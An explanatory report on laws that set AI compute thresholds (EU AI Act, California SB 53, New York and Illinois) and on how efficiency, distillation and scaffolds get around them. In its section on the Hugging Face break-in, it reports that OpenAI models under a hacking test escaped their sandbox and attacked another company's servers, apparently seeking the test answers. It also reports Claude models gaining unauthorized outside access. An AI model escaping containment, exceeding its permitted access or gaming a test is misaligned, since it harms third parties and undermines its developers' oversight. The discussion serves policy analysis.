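# Regulatory thresholds for AI models beyond training compute: new architectures, modalities and elicitation methods

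## What is a training-compute threshold, and why do regulators use one?

A training-compute threshold is a fixed number of arithmetic operations, set in law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra duties. Training compute means all the computation used to produce the model. The duties may include publishing a safety plan, telling a government office about the model, or reporting accidents. They don't apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is, unless the law covers it in some other way.

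According to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first training-compute threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office. The European Union adopted its AI Act, with a lower threshold, in June 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold that same year, but the governor vetoed it. A successor that relies mainly on transparency became law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. In all of these instruments, the threshold is a proxy for how much harm a model could do, which legislators cannot measure directly.

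### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. To train it, a developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the network predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the prediction is off. Each multiplication or addition in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, so it relates to training compute as a car's speed relates to the distance it has travelled.

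For a standard (dense) language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

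Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but only a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26, so the model is not a "frontier model" under California law.

Regulators can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B would take roughly 200,000 chip-weeks. It takes more in practice because chips in a large training run do not reach their rated speed. A cloud company can make this calculation for a customer without examining the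 model.

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler think this matters little, because the compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and a modest measurement error is small by comparison. (At that rate, compute grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months.) Their argument is good enough for most models, but it is weaker for a model close to a threshold, where a disagreement over which operations to count can decide whether the law applies.

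### From compute to capability

Scaling laws are the reason to expect a count of training operations to bear on a model's danger. They describe how a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls along a smooth curve as developers add training compute, parameters and data. Capabilities, meaning the concrete tasks a model can complete, tend to improve as loss falls, but unevenly across tasks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

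Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that credits only exact answers can show a sudden jump where a test that gives partial credit would show gradual improvement. The article responds that exact answers often matter, as they do in arithmetic and driving. Larger models also did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though Heim and Koessler note that performance on some of these recovered with still more scale. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute can therefore estimate roughly how capable it is overall, compared with other models built in the same way, but can judge much less reliably whether it can do a particular dangerous task.

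### The lines now in law

The European Union's *AI Act* has the lowest general threshold. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as a "model with systemic risk", which carries extra duties. Exceeding the compute threshold is one of several ways a model can enter this class. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also place a model in it by decision. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, legislators amended the Act in 2026, parts of it already apply, and it takes full effect in 2028.

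The American state laws share a template. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word. All three laws put heavier duties on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They also address the same catastrophic risk, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

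The three laws differ in timing and strictness. New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois governor signed on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out that law's yearly independent audit, which no other state requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all of these states.

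| Instrument | Line | Status, December 2026 | Main duties above the line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, applies in part | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | European Union; Heim and Koessler |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked | Notify the government of current and planned training; report on the security of the weights; share the results of adversarial testing | Heim and Koessler |
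| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | Publish a transparency report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | New York State Senate |
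| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Illinois General Assembly |

The Executive Order also set a far lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's threshold could change, because the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it.

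### Disclosure, notification and approval

The duties in the table give the state different amounts of control over a release. Disclosure requires a developer to publish or file information, but doesn't hold up the release. Notification requires a developer to tell an authority about a particular model or event so that officials can investigate if they choose, but the release still goes ahead. Pre-deployment approval prohibits a developer from releasing a model until an authority has reviewed and approved it.

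None of the five instruments requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In California, a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can publish on launch day without an official having read the report. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Executive Order went further by requiring companies to notify the government while they were training a model or planning to train one, but it still let them decide whether to release it.

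The New York and Illinois statutes require large developers to register, but neither makes a release depend on an official's judgement of whether the model is safe, as a licence would. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and a missing statement costs $1,000 a day. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three people whom officials can contact. It contains no evaluation of the model.

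Europe comes closer to an approval regime. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But a provider may release its model unless the Commission intervenes, whereas an approval regime would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it. Stan (2026) describes a similar US proposal in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The September 2026 draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

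### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest argument for compute thresholds. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. But they argue that it is still the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

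The case for a training-compute threshold rests on practical properties that other measures lack. The most important is that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, because large runs are expensive and so are planned in detail. A regulator can then ask for precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, while the model is still in training. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and users can't be counted until after its release. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it from records of hardware use without learning trade secrets.

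Training compute is also hard to reduce without making the model less capable, and so presumably less risky, if the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. A benchmark score is easier to change without really changing what the model can do. Heim and Koessler accept that algorithms improve and that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time, but they see this as gradual technical progress that regulators can adjust for.

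Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. The paper estimates that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in hardware rental and one of 10^25 about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. This argument is much stronger for the American thresholds of 10^26 than for the European one of 10^25. A well-funded start-up could already afford $7 million in 2024, and the paper cites estimates that the amount of machine-learning computation a dollar buys doubles every two years or so. The state legislatures evidently did not want to rely on compute alone to spare small developers, so their laws also include a revenue test.

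Heim and Koessler argue that a crude filter such as training compute should trigger only inexpensive, provisional requirements. Expensive, definitive ones should depend on a better measure, such as an evaluation of what the model can do. They compare this with rules in other fields, such as the EU's Digital Services Act. Under the Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess its systemic risks, but the user count does not determine what the platform must do about them. Heim and Koessler would not use compute in most AI rules, including those on copyright, privacy and discrimination in hiring, where the harm does not depend on the size of the training run.

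Pre-deployment approval is about as costly and definitive as a requirement can be. Under their principle, a compute threshold could therefore select models for review, but it could not determine which of them to approve, and it would offer no assurance about models below the threshold.

### The objection that the link is too weak

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, challenged the premise in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned her argument into a primer for policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it has a stake in how governments regulate them. The argument is that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because the quantity measured, such as birth weight, has a direct and well-evidenced relation to the harm, whereas in AI that relation is weak at two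 points.

Training compute does not fully determine a model's capability. Cleaner data, a better network design, and techniques applied after the main training run can each improve a model with no additional compute. Cohere notes that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion, and that its own Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. A model's risk depends not only on its capability but also on the setting in which people use it, what was in its training data, and how much work its developer put into safety. Cohere expects a fixed threshold to misdirect scrutiny towards large models that may be harmless, and to reward developers for focusing on the threshold rather than the risk.

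The examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, for two reasons. First, they compare parameter counts, which are only one factor in estimating compute; a small model with a very long training run can use more FLOP than a large model with a short one. Second, they compare models from different generations. BLOOM dates from 2022 and Falcon 180B from 2023, while the models that beat them came out in 2024. The examples mostly show that developers learn to build more capable models with fewer resources, which Heim and Koessler accept. This is a strong argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for years, but a weaker one against using compute to sort models of the same generation and general design.

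Cohere also warned in its July 2024 primer that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds, so the rules would overlook present risks. This complaint was soon outdated, because Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the European threshold, came out the same month.

Cohere asks for thresholds that move over time, other measures alongside compute, and a clear method of counting compute, and Heim and Koessler want much the same. They disagree about how far a regulator can rely on compute in the meantime. That depends on whether the link between compute and capability changes slowly enough for regulators to keep up, or can fail suddenly for a particular model. Heim and Koessler expect a gradual shift. But their argument that compute is costly to change holds only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and it concerns the model at the end of training, before anyone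 has built anything around it.

Four terms describe what can vary outside those limits. A model's architecture is the design of its network, which determines how it turns inputs into outputs and how much capability it gains from a given amount of compute. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, robot actions or DNA sequences, and the relation between compute and danger can differ between modalities. Elicitation is drawing out a model's capabilities through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or light further training. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to plan and act, and adding one does not change the model's training compute.

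## Have capable models already fallen below the line, and would lowering it help?

Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which would give regulators time to adjust a threshold. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that some of its frontier models that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the threshold in all three American state laws.

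### Anthropic's disclosure

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. He said these include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

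McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts. However, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he said that the figure includes post-training, such as reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts post-training, so the company's figure and the statute's are comparable in that respect. It remains unclear whether Anthropic counts the computation used to generate artificial training text or to run a strong model to teach a smaller one.

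"Most" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because Anthropic sells models in several sizes and anyone would expect the small ones to fall below the line. It is more surprising that some frontier models did. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's most capable models, being above 10^26. He guessed that several versions of Claude Opus, the next tier down, are below it. Anthropic has an interest in advertising efficient training, but the figure is easier to believe because McCandlish used it to argue for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, and he conceded that publishing it helps competitors.

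An outside estimate also puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, below the American threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute when developers don't disclose it, puts the model at about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is two-thirds of the American threshold and more than six times the European one. The estimate includes pre-training (the first large run) and post-training, but not side uses such as generating artificial text. The true figure would have to be about 50% higher for GPT-5 to be a frontier model under California law.

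Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the line. But its main duties, including the safety framework and the transparency report, apply only to its models above the line, so it can release a very capable model below the line without publishing anything about it under SB 53. The whistleblower rules, by contrast, protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including those below the line.

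Even in October 2025, when SB 53 was new, outside analysts put only a few models over the 10^26 line (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law passed, so the public may still learn a good deal about models below the line, although the state can't require developers to share it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack another company,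 and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. It describes two models, one already public and one that OpenAI had not yet released.

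SB 53 was in force, but OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to the state. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defined in four ways.

| Kind of incident | What the law requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
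| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No known harm near that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

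The break-in closely matches one of the kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. However, it did not cause enough harm to meet the definition.

Only the provision on deception requires no injury or damage. It is also the only provision that excludes safety evaluations, and it excludes only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED reads this exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking and did not intend the models to leave the test environment, so an official could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. The official would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and breaking out of an environment is not obviously deception. California said that the hack did not meet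 the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

IT之家 reports another explanation from McCandlish, who argues that relying on the 10^26 line alone left the incident outside the rules. This may also be true, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it because the large laboratories generally keep their training compute secret. If both models were below the line, SB 53 would not have required a report even if someone had died, because it only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

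The definition of harm was therefore enough to exclude the incident, regardless of the models' training compute. Even with a threshold of 10^25, or no threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to California only if officials had made the argument about deception and won.

The California Assembly paper reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Some of those models were quite possibly below the 10^26 threshold, in which case both limits of the law would have applied at once.

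According to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. He also quotes an expert who thought the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller rivals would find the safeguards harder to afford. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)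 reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards. The state could evidently sue over the hack even though SB 53 had not entitled it to a report.

### What California's review recommends

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites among its reasons AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report with advice from four outside experts and released it on 18 November.

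The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident, and would need verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down.
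- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these recommendations sets a new compute threshold. Read literally, standards that "all AI companies must follow" would apply to developers below any threshold. But the same announcement also mentions independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the state would still need a way to decide which models are powerful.

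Wider incident reporting would address the limit that certainly excluded the Hugging Face break-in, and testing during training would cover models before release. Either change would have mattered more in July than a lower compute threshold.

The California Department of Technology's first yearly review of the definition of a frontier model, due by 1 January 2027, should include a recommendation on the threshold. SB 53 requires the department to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. The department must also consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These three criteria are close to Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute, so they favour keeping a compute threshold, though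 not necessarily at 10^26.

The department can only recommend. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, expects early choices, including which companies the law should cover, to shape California's approach for years.

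### How fast the compute for a given performance falls

How quickly a fixed threshold loses force depends on algorithmic efficiency, the researchers' term for how much performance developers get from each training operation.

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If a level of performance takes C operations today, then after m months it takes

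C × 2^(−m/8)

If the compute needed halves every eight months, training that took 10^26 FLOP takes an eighth as much after two years, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months, and that range makes a large difference to how long a threshold stays useful.

| Halving time | Compute after two years for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time until it takes 10^25 FLOP |
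|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

The last column also shows how much time a tenfold cut in the threshold would gain. At the central estimate, a threshold of 10^25 would cover the same level of performance in 27 months that a threshold of 10^26 covers now. Legislators would then have to lower it again.

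By this measure the American threshold is already out of date. The figure of 10^26 dates from the Executive Order of October 2023, 38 months before McCandlish's statement. If the eight-month rate held throughout, performance that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would now take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

That calculation extends the estimate past the period it covers. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which gives little direct evidence of their abilities in hacking or biology. Their data also end before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Some of the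 gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. Epoch AI argues that the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had spent the same extra compute on more pre-training. An eight-month halving time is probably too long for tasks that benefit from reasoning.

Developers can use the compute they save through greater efficiency to train more capable models, so efficiency alone does not bring frontier models below a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Had the largest runs grown from there at the historical rate of fourfold a year, they would now take about 10^27 FLOP. But McCandlish's statement shows that a leading developer advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that.

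Reasoning training could still raise total training compute. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon make up most of the total for frontier models. But McCandlish's figure includes reasoning training, and most of the year's Claude models stayed below 10^26 even with it.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He cannot see rivals' figures, but he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. If he is right, many of Anthropic's models fall between the two thresholds, while comparable models from other companies already exceed both.

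David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is a hundred times too low and would catch much less capable systems. He also argued that compliance costs would weigh most on start-ups and independent developers, and so help the established laboratories.

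McCandlish's statement, which came four days later, undercuts the complaint that the line is too far below frontier models. For a frontier model that took less than 10^26 FLOP, a line at 10^25 is less than tenfold below the model's training compute. Sacks may well be right about the largest runs at other companies, and his figure matches what the historical trend would predict. But a threshold has to suit the most efficient leading developer as well as the least efficient. If both men are right, frontier models now differ at least tenfold in training compute, and a line close to the largest runs will miss the more efficient models.

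Sacks has a point about start-ups, since some can afford the roughly $7 million in hardware rental for a training run of 10^25 operations. The revenue test addresses his objection. Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, and SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for them.

The exemption in SB 53 is partial. Any frontier developer, however small, must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the whistleblower rules. If California lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and changed nothing else, start-ups with models above it would take on those duties. The basic report is short, covering the developer's website and contact details and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. The act's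 civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. The added burden would be real but small, far less than that of a safety framework or an audit.

The revenue test has its own weakness, which better algorithms make worse. It works as long as only rich companies can afford to build dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving, a company with little revenue will eventually be able to train a model as capable as today's frontier, and the revenue test will exempt that company however low the compute threshold is set. In its SB 53 findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." A legislature that accepts more of Sacks's objection should expect this problem sooner.

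Lowering the threshold would also make it harder to enforce. At the rated speed of the Nvidia A100, the chip in Heim and Koessler's example, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 40,000 chips for three months, and a run of 10^25 about 4,000. Many more data centres can manage the smaller run, so a regulator who relied on cloud companies' records would have more data centres to watch. backslashN raises the same worry about proposed international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters, since dangerous models may soon need only smaller ones.

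### How many models each line would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26 (both are 90% ranges). It also forecasts that the number of new models passing a fixed threshold will grow each year.

Cutting the threshold tenfold would therefore roughly double the number of models above it. Both ranges are so wide that the top of the range for 10^26 is well above the bottom of the range for 10^25. Uncertainty about how many models developers will train affects the count about as much as the choice of threshold does.

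The forecast is based on past growth in training compute, and McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to adjust it. If other developers follow Anthropic and improve their models without larger training runs, fewer models than expected will pass 10^26. More of the capable ones will fall between the lower threshold and 10^26, so the lower threshold would matter more than the forecast suggests. The forecast also counts models, while many legal duties apply to companies, so a developer with ten models above the threshold writes one safety framework.

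Whether a few hundred models is too many depends on what the rule requires. For each extra model, a disclosure rule makes the developer publish another document, much of which it has probably written already, while pre-deployment approval requires the regulator to have staff who can judge the model. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is easy to defend for disclosure, but for approval it would probably need the second, more selective test that Heim and Koessler recommend. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, observes that US bills have tended towards high training thresholds.

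### What no lower number would catch

Epoch AI points out that if only pre-training efficiency were changing, regulators could keep up by periodically revising the threshold. Several other developments would make even a revised threshold ineffective.

Distillation is the clearest case, because a small model can learn from a large one with a fraction of the compute, and policies typically count only the small model's own training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability and used about 3% of the compute. If a student of a 10^26 model needed the same share, it would use 3 × 10^24, below both the European and American lines. DistilBERT was a small language model, and its ratio may not hold for frontier systems, but developers now routinely distil models because small ones are cheaper to run.

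Measuring a model's performance instead of its compute would avoid some of these problems, though the choice of measure matters. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on the day of McCandlish's statement, gives Anthropic's record of pre-training loss. Loss reflects efficiency gains in pre-training, which a FLOP count misses. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on pre-training loss would therefore miss much of the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

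Training compute doesn't measure the capability a scaffold adds to a model, so moving the threshold from 10^25 to any other level would not capture it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, connects a Claude model to outside tools and databases, and Epoch AI attributes much of the product's added ability to that design.

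## How can prompting, scaffolds and longer reasoning raise capability without a new model?

After training a model, the developer saves its weights, the final values of all its parameters. Users can still get much better results from the same weights by changing the prompt, how much the model writes before it answers, or what other software does with its output.

These methods use inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it processes or generates, assuming two FLOP per parameter, while its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A user can therefore apply thousands of times more computation than usual to one question and still use only a tiny fraction of the training compute.

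### Ways to get more from the same weights

The easiest method is a better prompt, which changes only the model's input. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is, so it can do very little computation on a question it has to answer immediately. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to work step by step. Each token it writes adds another pass through the network, and the model can read its intermediate results back from its own text. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question.

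Tools make up for things a model does badly, such as long multiplication or recalling recent events. The software around the model watches for a request to use a tool, runs it, and adds the result to the text the model is reading. Toolformer, a research model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools through extra training that slightly changed its weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that this took about 0.1% of its original training compute. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, maths and dates. Many current models learn general tool use during post-training, so a user can often add a new tool by describing it in the prompt.

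A scaffold lets a model carry out longer projects instead of only giving single answers. AutoGPT, an early example, had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, put them in order, save them to memory and carry them out. Another scaffold, Reflexion, prompts the model after each attempt to say how it could have done better and includes the reply in the next prompt, so the model improves during the task although its weights stay fixed. LATS, a more elaborate scaffold, has the model write several versions of a program, test them and return to the most promising one. With LATS, the older GPT-3.5 scored higher on a programming test than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, although GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much training compute.

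Several models can also work together. They may be copies of one model, each with its own instructions and record of the work, or different models, with one proposing answers and another checking them. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put a group of language-model agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents passed on invitations and turned up together at the right time.

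Such arrangements use a lot of inference compute. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, notes that one task can involve hundreds of model calls, and that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. The total can be that high across all of a model's users, but not for a single task of this size. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 500 calls of 20,000 tokens each would use about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, so it would take nearly five million such tasks to match the model's training compute.

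Reasoning models take chain of thought much further. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write long private reasoning before it answers. This training changes the weights once, and afterwards the developer or user can adjust the length of the reasoning without changing them again.

The game of Go provides a clean measurement of what thinking time adds. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 without searching ahead and 5,185 with search. By the standard rating formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

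### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. The chance that fifty independent tries all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is low, an evaluator who ran the problem once would most likely conclude that the model couldn't solve it.

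The 92% is only useful if somebody can tell which of the fifty answers is right, because an answer picked at random has only a 5% chance of being right. An imperfect checker only partly solves this problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in twenty. In a hundred tries, the model gives about five right answers and 95 wrong ones. The checker accepts the five right answers and about five of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time.

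Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, needs no checker. But it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. If the right answer comes up 5% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 20% of the time, more tries make the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer.

The tries also have to be independent, and a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose the 5% is an average over many problems, and the model solves half of them 10% of the time and the other half never. Fifty tries would solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second. The overall success rate would then be about 50% instead of 92%, and more tries would hardly raise it.

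The gains are large when there is a good way to check answers. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment on mathematical word problems in which a model wrote 100 solutions and a second model, trained to spot correct ones, chose the best. A 6-billion-parameter model with this help outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without it. AlphaCode is a system that writes programs, and its researchers discarded any program that failed the example tests supplied with the problem. The 300-million-parameter version with a million samples outperformed the 9-billion-parameter version with a thousand samples, although the larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

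Repeated attempts matter more for some dangers than others. An attacker who runs an exploit usually learns quickly whether it works, although each failure on a live system gives the defender a chance to notice. Testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks of skilled work, so having fifty candidate procedures is much less useful.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a reading test don't mean the same thing, so Davidson and colleagues convert improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. They define it in four steps:

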